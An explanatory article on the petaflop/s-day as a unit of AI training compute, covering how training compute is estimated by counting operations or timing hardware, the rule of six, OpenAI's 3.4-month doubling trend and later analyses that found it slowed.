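# The petaflop/s-day as a unit for measuring AI training compute

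## What a petaflop/s-day is

A petaflop/s-day is the amount of computation a machine does in one day at 10^15 arithmetic operations per second, which comes to 8.64×10^19 operations. AI researchers use it to state how much computation went into building a model. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez made the unit familiar in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a short analysis that charted the largest AI training runs since 2012 and found that the computation they used doubled every 3.4 months. The unit is also written as petaflops-day, PF-day or pfs-day.

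Amodei and Hernandez saw three things driving AI forward (algorithms, data and computation), and they wanted such a unit because computation is by far the easiest of these to measure. They chose to measure the computation used to train one model, rather than the speed of a chip or the capacity of the biggest data center, because they thought it was most likely to track how powerful the best models are.

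### A rate and an amount

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, is the rate at which a chip or a cluster of chips performs these operations. One petaflop/s is 10^15 FLOP/s.

The model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. In a training run, computers process many examples and adjust the parameters slightly at each step. Each step has a forward pass, which computes the model's output, and a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change to improve that output. Training compute is the total number of operations in these passes. The count normally excludes experiments and failed attempts before the final training run.

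Any such total depends on two conventions. The first concerns multiplication and addition, which many chips carry out together as a single instruction. Some authors count the pair as one operation, which halves their figures. OpenAI counts it as two, and so does Our World in Data's *ai training computation*, the documentation of a dataset on AI models, because chip makers usually rate their products that way. The second convention is to ignore precision, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts as much as one on more precise 32-bit numbers. OpenAI concedes that this makes "FLOP" a slight misnomer.

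The unit itself follows from one multiplication:

10^15 FLOP/s × 24 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour = 8.64×10^19 FLOP

The slash in "petaflop/s-day" belongs only to "petaflop/s", and the hyphen means "times". The unit is a speed multiplied by a day, just as a kilowatt-hour is a power multiplied by an hour. OpenAI makes this comparison in the footnote that defines the unit, where it calls the product of compute and time "a mental convenience". A watt is a rate of one joule per second, so a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, but anyone who runs a two-kilowatt heater for three hours can calculate the energy used as six kilowatt-hours without converting hours to seconds.

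The same footnote rounds the unit to "about 10^20 operations", which is about 16% too high. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues use the same round figure in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*. The rounding matters little when the estimate itself may be off by a factor of two or three, the accuracy OpenAI aimed for, but the exact value is better for converting a published figure.

| Amount | Equivalent |
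|---|---|
| 1 FLOP/s-day | 86,400 FLOP |
| 1 petaflop/s-day | 8.64×10^19 FLOP |
| 10^23 FLOP | 1,157 petaflop/s-days |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 116,000 petaflop/s-days |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 1.16 million petaflop/s-days |

### How large it is

One petaflop/s-day is almost exactly the work that one H100, a widely used AI chip, can do in a day of training at full speed. The specification page from NVIDIA, its manufacturer, lists 1,979 teraFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, or nearly two petaflop/s, with an asterisk beside the heading. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page, written for users of its computing cluster, explains that this figure assumes "sparsity" and that the value is half without it. With sparsity, the chip skips multiplications by zero when the network contains enough zeros in the right pattern. Sevilla and colleagues note in their discussion of the H100's predecessor that this shortcut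 matters only for running a finished model, so the H100's peak for training is about 0.99 petaflop/s.

No chip trains a model at its peak speed, because it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The share of peak speed that it achieves is its utilization. At 40% utilization, one H100 takes about two and a half days to perform a petaflop/s-day of computation. For its 2018 figures, OpenAI tried to estimate the operations that chips actually performed rather than their theoretical maximum.

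Equating one H100-day with one petaflop/s-day also works only for 16-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic the chip's peak doubles to 1,979 teraflop/s without sparsity, so a day at full speed yields about two petaflop/s-days. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, at 67 teraflop/s, one petaflop/s-day would take about 15 days. The number 1,979 appears twice in the chip's specifications with different meanings, which are easy to confuse. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, for example, uses the 8-bit figure of 1,979 teraflop/s as the peak speed of one H100 when it adds up the chips that AI companies use.

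AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that begins OpenAI's chart, trained for five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards and used less than a hundredth of a petaflop/s-day. A GTX 580 peaks at 1.58 teraflop/s, so a full petaflop/s-day would have taken the pair more than ten months at peak speed, or about 630 card-days. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (the same post, cited by its chart's title) lists the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days. One H100 at full speed could do that much computation in a little over two hours.

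These examples also show why "GPU-days" (days of work by one graphics processor) are a poor measure of compute. An H100 can perform over 600 times as many operations in a day as a GTX 580. Sevilla and colleagues compare counting GPU-days to measuring a journey in days of travel, which gives little idea of the distance unless one knows whether the traveler walked, rode or drove. A petaflop/s-day is a fixed number of operations because it specifies the speed as well as the time.

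The unit is most useful for sums about whole clusters. Suppose that a company trains a model for 90 days on 1,000 chips, each with a peak of one petaflop/s, at 40% utilization:

1,000 chips × 1 petaflop/s × 0.4 × 90 days = 36,000 petaflop/s-days

The calculation uses only numbers that an engineer would have at hand, and it doesn't involve seconds. Those are needed only to convert the answer to FLOP, which gives 36,000 × 8.64×10^19 = 3.1×10^24. (The rounded value of 10^20 would have given 3.6×10^24.) The same method can also find how long a run would take from its total compute. A run of 10^26 FLOP is 1.16 million petaflop/s-days, which would take the cluster about eight years at 400 petaflop/s-days per day. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would need 29 days.

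### FLOPS, FLOPs and FLOP/s

The abbreviations often cause errors. David Kuck introduced "flops" in 1974 for the speed of supercomputers, and FLOPS with a capital S still usually means operations per second. AI researchers also need a word for the total, and often write FLOPs with a small s as the plural of FLOP. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, a practical guide to such accounting, keeps this distinction and offers FLOP/s as an alternative for the rate. But only the capitalization of the S then distinguishes a speed from a total, which is inaudible in speech and inconsistent in print. The first row of NVIDIA's H100 table, for example, gives the speed of one version of the chip as 34 "teraFLOPS" and the speed of the other as 30 "teraFLOPs".

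OpenAI's own appendix also uses the same abbreviations for both rates and counts. Its estimate for AlexNet is a single line with two equals signs. The left side multiplies two graphics cards by the speed of each, 0.00158 "PF", then by 5.5 days of training and an assumed utilization of 33%. The middle is "500 PF", and the right side is the result, 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. The first PF is a rate in petaflop/s, while the second is a count of 500 petaFLOP, or 5×10^17 operations. The left side comes to 0.0057 and is already in petaflop/s-days, so the final result is right. Converting it to 500 petaFLOP requires multiplying by the 86,400 seconds in a day, a step the line omits. The entry for VGG, another image-recognition network, uses "16 GFLOPS" for the work of one forward pass and, a few lines later, "5.1 TFLOPS" for the speed of a graphics card.

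Confusing a rate with a total can change a conclusion. In one online discussion, someone compared the human brain's "10^16 flops" with the 10^23 flops used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 seemed to have used ten million times more than the brain, and the writer wondered why human-level AI had not arrived. The brain figure is almost certainly a rate, while the GPT-3 figure is a total. With the units written out, they are 10 petaflop/s and 1,157 petaflop/s-days. We can conclude only that a brain working at that speed would take about 116 days to perform as many operations as GPT-3's training did. Other estimates put the brain at 10^15 FLOP/s, in which case it would take a little over three years.

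Some writers on AI have therefore proposed dropping "FLOPs" and using FLOP for the amount, both singular and plural, and FLOP/s for the rate. The main objection is that people add an s to plurals without thinking, especially in speech, so the convention may never catch on. However, other unit symbols already take no plural s in writing, as in 5 V for five volts. Another suggestion is to say "operations", which would also cover the integer arithmetic that some AI systems use.

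The name "petaflop/s-day" is clumsy, but it avoids much of the confusion between amount and rate because it shows that the unit is a speed multiplied by a time. This works only if writers copy the name correctly. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper that models competition between states over AI, describes amount and rate as a stock and a flow and rightly equates one petaFLOPS-day with 86,400 petaFLOP. Shortly afterward, it gives "zettaFLOPS/day" as an example of a larger unit, which literally means a speed divided by a day.

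### Older units of the same kind

People were multiplying a computer's speed by a length of time to measure computation long before 2018. Those who factor large numbers to test the security of encryption reported their work in MIPS-years. *Factorization of a 512-Bit RSA Modulus* (Cavallar, Dodson and colleagues, 2000) defines one MIPS-year as a year's computation at a sustained speed of one million instructions per second. The factorization it reports, of the 155-digit number RSA-155, took about 8,400 MIPS-years. The 129-digit RSA-129 had taken 5,000 in 1994.

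The codebreakers had much the same reason for their unit as AI researchers have for theirs: processor time means little unless one knows how fast the machines were. The main stage of the RSA-155 work used 35.7 years of processor time on about 300 PCs and workstations in six countries. Dividing the total in MIPS-years by that time suggests an average speed of some 235 million instructions per second. Any such unit measures the amount of computation done, not how hard the problem was or how well the computation was used. RSA-130, one digit longer than RSA-129, took only 1,000 MIPS-years two years later, thanks to a better algorithm.

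The teraflops-year is even closer to the petaflop/s-day. It comes from lattice physics, which simulates quarks on a grid of points in space and time. *Future Perspectives in Lattice Field Theory*, a 1999 review, lists estimates of 2.5, 13 and 150 "Tflops-years" for large simulations by different methods. The highest corresponds to 409 days on a 131 teraflop/s machine, or about 54 petaflop/s-days. *Lattice QCD*, a 2002 talk, defines the unit as the number of operations that a computer with a sustained speed of 10^12 per second performs in one year. OpenAI's definition differs only in the size of the numbers, and it too is based on sustained rather than theoretical speed.

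Even the slashed spelling is older than the post. The *Report of the Snowmass 2013 Computing Frontier working group* (2013), a planning document for American particle physics, measures computing in "Tflop/sec-yrs". It converts 290 million core-hours (hours of work by one processor core) into about 90 of these units and another 140 million into only 22, so a core-hour in the first case represented about twice as much computation as one in the second. Using the year as a unit is also difficult because large machines stand idle for part of it. The *ASCR/HEP Exascale Requirements Review Report* (2016) counts a year as 8,000 hours, about 9% short of a calendar year. Physicists still use units of this kind, with larger prefixes. *Lattice QCD and the Computational Frontier* (2022) gives its computing requirements in sustained "Exaflop hours", each equal to about 42 petaflop/s-days.

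Physicists had been using a similar unit, the teraflops-year, since the 1990s, so OpenAI did not invent this kind of unit. A full calendar teraflops-year is 0.365 petaflop/s-days, which makes the newer unit less than three times as large. The step between them is so small that someone may well have written "petaflop-day" before OpenAI's May 2018 post, which defines the unit in a footnote without crediting a source or claiming to have coined it. The post brought the unit into general use in AI, at a size that suited the models of the day. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that training runs first reached one petaflop/s-day only around 2016.

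## How a training run is turned into a number

Companies rarely publish how many operations a training run took, so someone usually has to work the number out from other details. For its 2018 chart, OpenAI estimated the operations that the chips performed, counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations and treating each operation the same regardless of numerical precision. It also left out ensembles, in which researchers train several networks separately and average their answers. A team that trained five copies of a network therefore used five times the compute shown on the chart.

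OpenAI calculated its totals for most papers by counting operations from the design of the network, and for a significant minority by working from the chips used and the time they ran. Where it could, it used both methods as a check, and in most cases it also confirmed the details with the researchers who had trained the model.

### Counting operations

The count is a single product:

multiply-adds per forward pass × 2 × 3 × training examples × epochs

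An epoch is one pass through all the training examples. A multiply-add, the basic step of a neural network, multiplies an input by a parameter and adds the result to a running sum. The factor of 2 counts these two operations.

The factor of 3 covers the forward and backward passes together. In the backward pass, each layer needs two calculations: how the error changes with the layer's parameters, and how it changes with the layer's inputs. The backward pass through the previous layer uses the second result. Sevilla and colleagues explain that each calculation takes about as many operations as the layer's forward pass, so the backward pass takes about twice as many as the forward pass. The ratio is approximate. The first layer can skip the second calculation because no layer comes before it. Updating the parameters also takes operations, but these matter only if the updates happen after every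 few examples.

The paper on ResNet, an image-recognition network from 2015, gives the number of multiply-adds in a forward pass, so OpenAI used it as an example:

11.4×10^9 × 2 × 3 × 1.2×10^6 images × 128 epochs = 1.05×10^19 FLOP

Dividing by 8.64×10^19 gives 0.122 petaflop/s-days, while OpenAI reports 0.117. The 4% difference doesn't matter for an estimate of this kind, but the appendix contains larger mistakes.

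When a paper doesn't give the number of multiply-adds, one can count them layer by layer. DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games, begins with 16 filters. Each filter covers patches of 8 by 8 pixels in three channels, at 20 by 20 positions on the screen, so the layer takes 20 × 20 × 3 × 16 × 8 × 8 = 1.23 million multiply-adds. Two more layers bring the total to 2.55 million. Training made five million updates on 32 examples each, so the run took about 2.4×10^15 FLOP, or 0.00003 petaflop/s-days. One H100 running at full speed could do that in under three seconds.

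Sevilla and colleagues did the same for the original transformer and found that a forward pass takes 3.1×10^8 FLOP per token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying this by the factor of 3, the 25,000 tokens in each batch and the 300,000 batches gives 7.0×10^18 FLOP, or 0.081 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI's figure of 0.089 is about 10% higher.

### Timing the hardware

The other method needs no knowledge of the network:

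number of chips × peak speed × days × utilization

Utilization is the weak point of the estimate because few papers report it. OpenAI assumed 33% for GPUs and 17% for CPUs, based on its own experience, unless it had more specific information.

For AlexNet, hardware time gives 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. Counting operations gives

1.2×10^6 images × 90 epochs × 0.75×10^9 × 2 × 3 = 4.9×10^17 FLOP

which OpenAI prints as 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. The listed inputs actually give 0.0056 by counting and 0.0057 by hardware time, so the two methods agree even better than the printed results suggest.

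OpenAI used both methods to estimate four other runs: Seq2Seq, a translation network; VGG, an image-recognition network; DeepSpeech2, a speech-recognition network; and Neural Architecture Search, which trained 12,800 networks to find a good design. The table compares OpenAI's published results, in petaflop/s-days, with values recalculated from OpenAI's inputs.

| Run | Counting, printed | Counting, recalculated | Hardware time, printed | Hardware time, recalculated |
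|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 0.085 | 0.129 | 0.093 | 0.092 |
| VGG | 0.098 | 0.099 | 0.12 | 0.101 |
| DeepSpeech2 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 22 | 22 | 31 | 31 |

The largest disagreement is a factor of about 1.4 on either set of figures. OpenAI's close match for Seq2Seq depends on an arithmetic error: the calculation lists 7.5 epochs, but the printed result is close to what five epochs would give. For VGG, an error has the opposite effect, hiding an almost perfect match.

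Dividing the operation count by what the chips could have done at peak speed also gives the utilization that each run must have achieved, if the other inputs are right. It comes to 32% for AlexNet and VGG, 46% for Seq2Seq, 61% for DeepSpeech2 and 24% for Neural Architecture Search. One-third was therefore a sensible default, though for a single run it could be wrong by nearly a factor of two. (For DeepSpeech2, OpenAI assumed 50%.)

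### Where the estimates go wrong

OpenAI warned that an estimate from hardware time alone could easily be off by a factor of two. Its figure for Neural Machine Translation, a Google translation system, is less certain than that. The published hardware details give 2.4 petaflop/s-days, but the production version used 100 to 1,000 times as much data and went through it once instead of ten times, so it needed 10 to 100 times as much computation. OpenAI took the geometric mean of 10 and 100, about 32, and arrived at 79 petaflop/s-days. The full range is 24 to 240 petaflop/s-days, before any error in the assumed utilization.

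Multiply-adds are also easy to miscount. OpenAI's calculation for AlexNet labels 0.75 billion multiply-adds as "GFLOPS" and then doubles them to count each as two operations. Anyone who took the label literally would leave out the doubling and get half the correct total. Some profilers (programs that count a network's operations) treat a multiply-add as one operation and others as two. Sevilla and colleagues found that profilers can also be very inaccurate because they ignore any operation their programmers haven't covered.

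Counting operations by hand can produce large errors. The compute needed for a filter layer, like the first layer of DQN, depends on the size of the filter and the number of positions where the network applies it. Sevilla and colleagues give the correct formula in a table, but their worked example squares the height and width of the image where it should square the width of the filter. For a 400 by 400 pixel image and 5 by 5 filters, the example gives 1.02×10^12 FLOP, which is 6,400 times the correct figure of 1.6×10^8. A second estimate based on hardware time would reveal an error that large.

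### Language models and the factor of six

Counting is much simpler for language models. In a standard transformer, nearly every parameter takes part in one multiply-add for each token. A forward pass therefore costs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and the backward pass brings this to 6:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in training, with repeated text counted each time. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so

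6 × 175×10^9 × 300×10^9 = 3.15×10^23 FLOP

or about 3,650 petaflop/s-days. The usual figures of 3.14×10^23 FLOP and 3,640 petaflop/s-days come from the more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters. The 10^23 in the comparison with the brain was therefore too low by a factor of three.

The rule leaves out part of the work of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in the model's context (the text it takes in at once). The ratio of omitted work to counted work is roughly the context length divided by 12 times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model). GPT-3 had a context of 2,048 tokens and a width of 12,288, so the ratio was just over 1%. If the same model had trained on contexts of a million tokens, the omitted work would have been nearly seven times the counted work.

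The calculation also needs a correction for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the manual for a large public database of AI models, counts only the experts that are active for a given token. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, would thus need one-twentieth of the training compute calculated from all its parameters.

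### Current practice

Epoch AI still uses both of OpenAI's methods. It enters a developer's own compute figure if there is one. Otherwise it prefers to count operations, because the hardware-time method usually requires a guess at utilization, the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful training operations. Epoch AI considers 30–50% typical for large runs spread over many chips, but its database has a utilization figure for only 63 of its 3,731 models.

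Its example of the hardware method is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020 for about 2,500 days of work by one V100 chip. Epoch AI assumes 16-bit arithmetic, in which a V100 peaks at 0.125 petaflop/s, and 30% utilization:

2,500 chip-days × 0.125 petaflop/s × 0.3 = 94 petaflop/s-days

Epoch AI writes the result as 8.1×10^21 FLOP, which requires also multiplying by the 86,400 seconds in a day. It could use both methods for Llama 2-70B, a well-documented language model from Meta. Hardware time gives 7.7×10^23 FLOP, and the rule of six gives 8.4×10^23, which is 9% higher.

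Estimates can agree this closely only when a developer publishes the details. Epoch AI has a training compute figure for 38% of the models in its database, and it rates each record by its least certain figure. It expects a "confident" value to be within a factor of 3 of the truth 90% of the time, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. GPT-4 is rated "speculative" because its estimate relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training.

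When even such reports are missing, Epoch AI can estimate a model's compute from its test scores. It fits curves to the scores of models whose compute it knows, then uses them to find how much compute would explain the model's scores. This assumes that the developer used its compute about as efficiently as the others did. Because the estimates are based on test scores, they are useless for studying how compute affects those scores, and Epoch AI recommends leaving them out of such research.

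Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, based on public statements that Epoch describes as often vague. In 16-bit arithmetic, that would be about 10 million petaflop/s-days at full speed, or 3 to 5 million at 30–50% utilization.

A disclosure in December 2026 showed how far off outside estimates can be. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had each used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many far less, as 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). On LessWrong, backslashN added in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure included reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied there, revising a guess that the Claude Opus 4 models had used 3×10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic, the work of about 50,000 H100s. Nesov now favored 16-bit arithmetic on the equivalent of 25,000 H100s, which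 would have done a quarter of the operations, since half as many chips would have run at half the speed.

Nesov's correction also shows why precision matters, even though Epoch AI, like OpenAI, gives all operations equal weight. The same number of chip-hours yields a larger total in low-precision arithmetic. Epoch AI notes that its estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model, could vary by a factor of four because details about precision and the use of the chip's faster circuits are missing.

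### What counts as training

Until about 2024, most language models got nearly all their training during pretraining, one long stage in which they learned to predict text. The later stages, or post-training, typically used a hundredth as much compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Leaving them out of an estimate therefore changed the total very little. Since then, developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training reinforces the successful ones.

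Reinforcement learning makes both methods harder to apply. Generating an attempt takes only forward passes, at about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so the factor of six is too high for any attempt the model doesn't learn from. Chips also sit idle more often during generation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% utilization for pretraining on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections, but only 5–20% for reinforcement learning (1–10% in their appendix). A thousand chips with a peak of one petaflop/s each would perform 2,500 petaflop/s-days in ten days at 25% utilization but only 500 at 5%. Estimating compute from hardware time therefore requires knowing how long each stage took.

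The total normally excludes experiments, though they account for most spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over roughly the following year. The boundary is not always clear. OpenAI's 2018 figure for Neural Architecture Search includes all 12,800 candidate networks because the search was itself the training method. Synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, is a harder case today. Epoch AI leaves open whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train the larger model that generated its data.

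The European Union's AI Act attaches legal duties to training compute, so the European Commission explains how to estimate it in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission describes the same two methods, which it calls "architecture-based" and "hardware-based", gives the rule of six for large standard transformers, and counts all operations equally regardless of precision. Developers may use any other method if they document their assumptions and believe the result is accurate within 30%. That is much stricter than OpenAI's factor of two to three, but developers can measure their own utilization, which outsiders have to guess.

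The Commission has a narrow definition of training compute and a broad one. For most models, it counts only the operations that contribute directly to changing the parameters. To decide whether a model poses "systemic risk", it also counts other work that improved the model, including generating synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, all 100 count. The broad definition excludes failed experiments, safety tests and the training of a larger model whose outputs the new one learns from.

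A footnote in these instructions mistakenly uses a model's parameter count where it should use the model's width. According to the footnote, the rule of six works when the parameter count is far larger than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. A model with a billion parameters and a context of a million tokens would easily meet this condition, even though attention would account for most of the computation.

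In one of the Commission's examples, the assumed utilization determines whether an image model's estimated training compute exceeds the guidelines' threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The Commission bases the estimate on 200,000 hours on A100 chips, with a peak of 0.3 petaflop/s and a utilization of 50%. The result is 1.08×10^23 FLOP, just above the threshold. At 30%, the other end of Epoch AI's typical range, it would be 6.5×10^22 FLOP.

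## The 3.4-month doubling and what became of it

OpenAI's 2018 chart shows 15 AI systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two game-playing systems that DeepMind presented in late 2017. The vertical axis gives training compute in petaflop/s-days on a logarithmic scale, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. Compute doubles every 3.4 months along the line OpenAI fitted to the points, and AlphaGo Zero used more than 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet.

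A 300,000-fold increase is 18.2 doublings. AlphaGo Zero came out about 61 months after AlexNet, so each doubling took a little over 3.3 months, which is consistent with the 3.4-month figure. At 3.4 months per doubling, compute grows by a factor of about 11.5 a year, which OpenAI rounds to ten.

OpenAI first gave the doubling time as 3.5 months. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), published the day after OpenAI's post, preserves that wording and a caption with the fitted value of 3.43 months, so the later change to 3.4 only improved the rounding. OpenAI also revised its comparison with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. It lengthened the interval from 18 months to two years, so the growth expected over the period fell from 12 times to 7 times.

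### What the line was drawn through

OpenAI chose systems that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail for an estimate. The sample is therefore not random, and it includes systems that did not set compute records. For example, DQN, which learned to play Atari games, came out more than a year after AlexNet and used about 1/200 as much compute.

The appendix contains worked calculations for 11 of the 15 systems. It has none for GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network from 2014, or for the three most recent systems on the chart: a bot that played the video game Dota 2, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. Readers therefore cannot check the chart's highest estimate, 1,860 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero.

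The steep slope doesn't depend on that one point. OpenAI's figures rise from 0.0058 petaflop/s-days for AlexNet to 79 for Google's Neural Machine Translation system four years later, a doubling every 3.5 months. Any value in the translation system's range of 24 to 240 petaflop/s-days gives a doubling time between 3.1 and 4.0 months.

OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers being able to use more chips at once. Before 2012, researchers seldom trained neural networks on GPUs. From 2012 to 2014, most runs on the chart used one to eight GPUs and totaled 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days. Over the next two years, large runs used 10 to 100 GPUs, which were also faster, and totaled 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days. Researchers usually divided the training examples among the chips, and beyond a certain number, each extra chip helped less.

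In 2016 and 2017 researchers raised the limit on parallel training by using very large batches of examples, searches that trained many candidate networks side by side, and systems that learned from their own play. Google's specialized AI chips and faster connections between chips also helped. OpenAI attributed part of the growth in training compute to better hardware, but most of it to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them.

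On this explanation, the trend's future depended largely on money. OpenAI believed that the largest runs of 2018 used hardware that cost less than $10 million. Companies already owned many more chips for running finished models, and the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware, so OpenAI concluded that "absolute limits remain far away". But at the trend's pace, spending that started at $5 million would grow tenfold a year and pass $1 trillion in just over five years, if chips got no cheaper. OpenAI wrote that the trend could last several more years given enough economic incentive, and that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term".

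In November 2019 OpenAI added older systems to its analysis, going back to 1959 and the perceptron, a simple neural network. The compute used to train them doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law, until growth sped up sharply around 2012. Booms and slumps in AI funding had little visible effect on the trend. The older estimates are much rougher because many of the papers omitted details of the computers, so OpenAI aimed only to be accurate within a factor of ten. OpenAI thought the available computers and people's reluctance to spend more on experiments had probably both limited compute before 2012.

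### How long could anyone pay for it?

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) worked out when the largest training runs would become prohibitively expensive. Their compute was growing tenfold every year, while the price of computation had been falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so their cost would grow tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments.

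A technology company that put its whole research budget of about $20 billion into one run could keep up for another 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could last five to six years if it spent 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, about the share it spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak. Specialized chips that made computation a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years, which gives an outer limit of about ten. (Carey's calculation confuses years per tenfold increase with tenfold increases per year, which makes these periods 7–9% too long.)

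Carey also used the petaflop/s-day to price a simulation of a human brain from birth to age 18. The median of the estimates that AI Impacts had collected was 10^18 FLOP/s, or 1,000 petaflop/s:

1,000 petaflop/s × 365 days × 18 years = 6.6 million petaflop/s-days

Carey rounds this to 7 million. With the lowest and highest estimates of the brain's speed, the result ranges from 200 to 7×10^13 petaflop/s-days. An AI trained with that much compute would match an 18-year-old only if it learned as efficiently as a person does and had similar data and built-in knowledge. On OpenAI's trend, the largest runs would have reached the median figure around the end of 2021. They came close in July 2025 with xAI's Grok 4, whose training Epoch AI puts at about 5×10^26 FLOP, or 5.8 million petaflop/s-days. (That is a little more than its chip-hours imply at typical utilization in 16-bit arithmetic.)

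According to Carey, Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told a US House committee that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five years using only proven hardware, a bolder forecast than the post's. Carey estimated that private companies would have had to drop out before then.

Brockman had also cited the trend as a reason to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might be near. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, argued that the same data could support the opposite view. If compute had grown faster than people realized, then each unit of it had contributed less to progress than they thought. Such fast growth was also harder to sustain. Anyone who credited compute with much of AI's progress should therefore expect a slowdown fairly soon, and expect the systems available at that point to be disappointing. People usually draw this conclusion in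 other fields. In drug research, for example, spending has grown exponentially while the pace of discovery has not, and observers see the rising cost as a bad sign.

Garfinkel also considers a reply based on thresholds. If AI needs roughly as much compute as the human brain before it can do most of what people do, faster growth in compute would bring that point closer, even if the returns until then had been poor. Anyone making this case would have to estimate the threshold independently, show that compute would reach it before growth stalled, and show that little else was needed. Garfinkel doubts that anyone could do all three convincingly. Even a successful argument would mainly lead people who already expected AGI soon to expect it sooner.

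Growth in compute slowed, as Garfinkel predicted, but the disappointment did not follow. GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which could only play Go, yet it could attempt a wide range of language tasks.

### Later models fall below the line

Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's chart in 2021 and found that the trend had ended at about the time of the post. The compute of the largest run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) reports Lyzhov's estimate that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. (The published figures are 3,640 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3 and 1,860 for AlphaGo Zero, which is almost exactly one doubling in 31 months.) A run on the trend line would have needed about 100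 times GPT-3's compute, which Lyzhov estimated would cost $200 million to $1.5 billion.

Sevilla and colleagues then tested the trend on a larger dataset. For the period from AlexNet to AlphaZero, they had 31 models instead of OpenAI's 15 and found a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months. This supports OpenAI's result for that period, though with a wide margin of error. Over the whole period from 2012 to early 2022, the doubling time was 5.7 months.

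They offer two explanations for the difference. The simpler one is that a single trend slowed after 2017, from doubling every 3.7 months to every 4.5. That slowdown alone cannot explain the average of 5.7 months, which is longer than either doubling time. The trend would also have needed a sudden drop, because the first fitted line ends at about 10^21 FLOP and the second starts at 5×10^19, twenty times lower.

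The second explanation, which they prefer, is that there were two trends. A few companies began to train exceptionally large models in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, while everyone else continued at about the same pace. The compute used to train ordinary models doubled every 4.5 months before the end of 2017 and every 4.2 months afterward. For the very large models, it doubled only every 8.7 months after 2017. OpenAI's line was steeper than the ordinary trend because it started with ordinary models and ended with very large ones.

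This account removes the drop, but it depends on judging which models belong in which group. Sevilla and colleagues first sorted them by eye and chose a numerical cutoff afterward, and they say they are not confident in the distinction. The possible reasons they give for the slower growth of the largest models include the 2020–22 chip shortage, the difficulty of building large clusters, limited budgets, and companies keeping large models secret.

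Two years later, with three times as many compute estimates, Epoch AI defined the frontier more simply as the models that were among the ten largest when they were released. The compute used to train them grew by a factor of 5.3 a year from 2010 to May 2024, but the growth slowed around 2018. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that researchers had at first used only a small part of the computing power available to them, but that past about 10^22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build.

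The size of the slowdown depends on whether the trend includes AlphaGo Zero and its close relative AlphaGo Master. Epoch AI found that the two systems distort the frontier trend, because their high compute values in 2017 make growth look faster before that year and slower after it. Growth since 2018 is 3.3 times a year with both systems included and 4.2 times without them.

### How large was AlphaGo Zero?

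Estimates of AlphaGo Zero's compute differ by a factor of almost 250. OpenAI's estimate is 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6×10^23 FLOP. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), Epoch AI's survey of models above 10^23 FLOP, also lists AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first two to pass that mark. But Epoch AI's current table of models gives AlphaGo Zero 6.5×10^20 FLOP, or 7.5 petaflop/s-days, and AlphaGo Master about half that.

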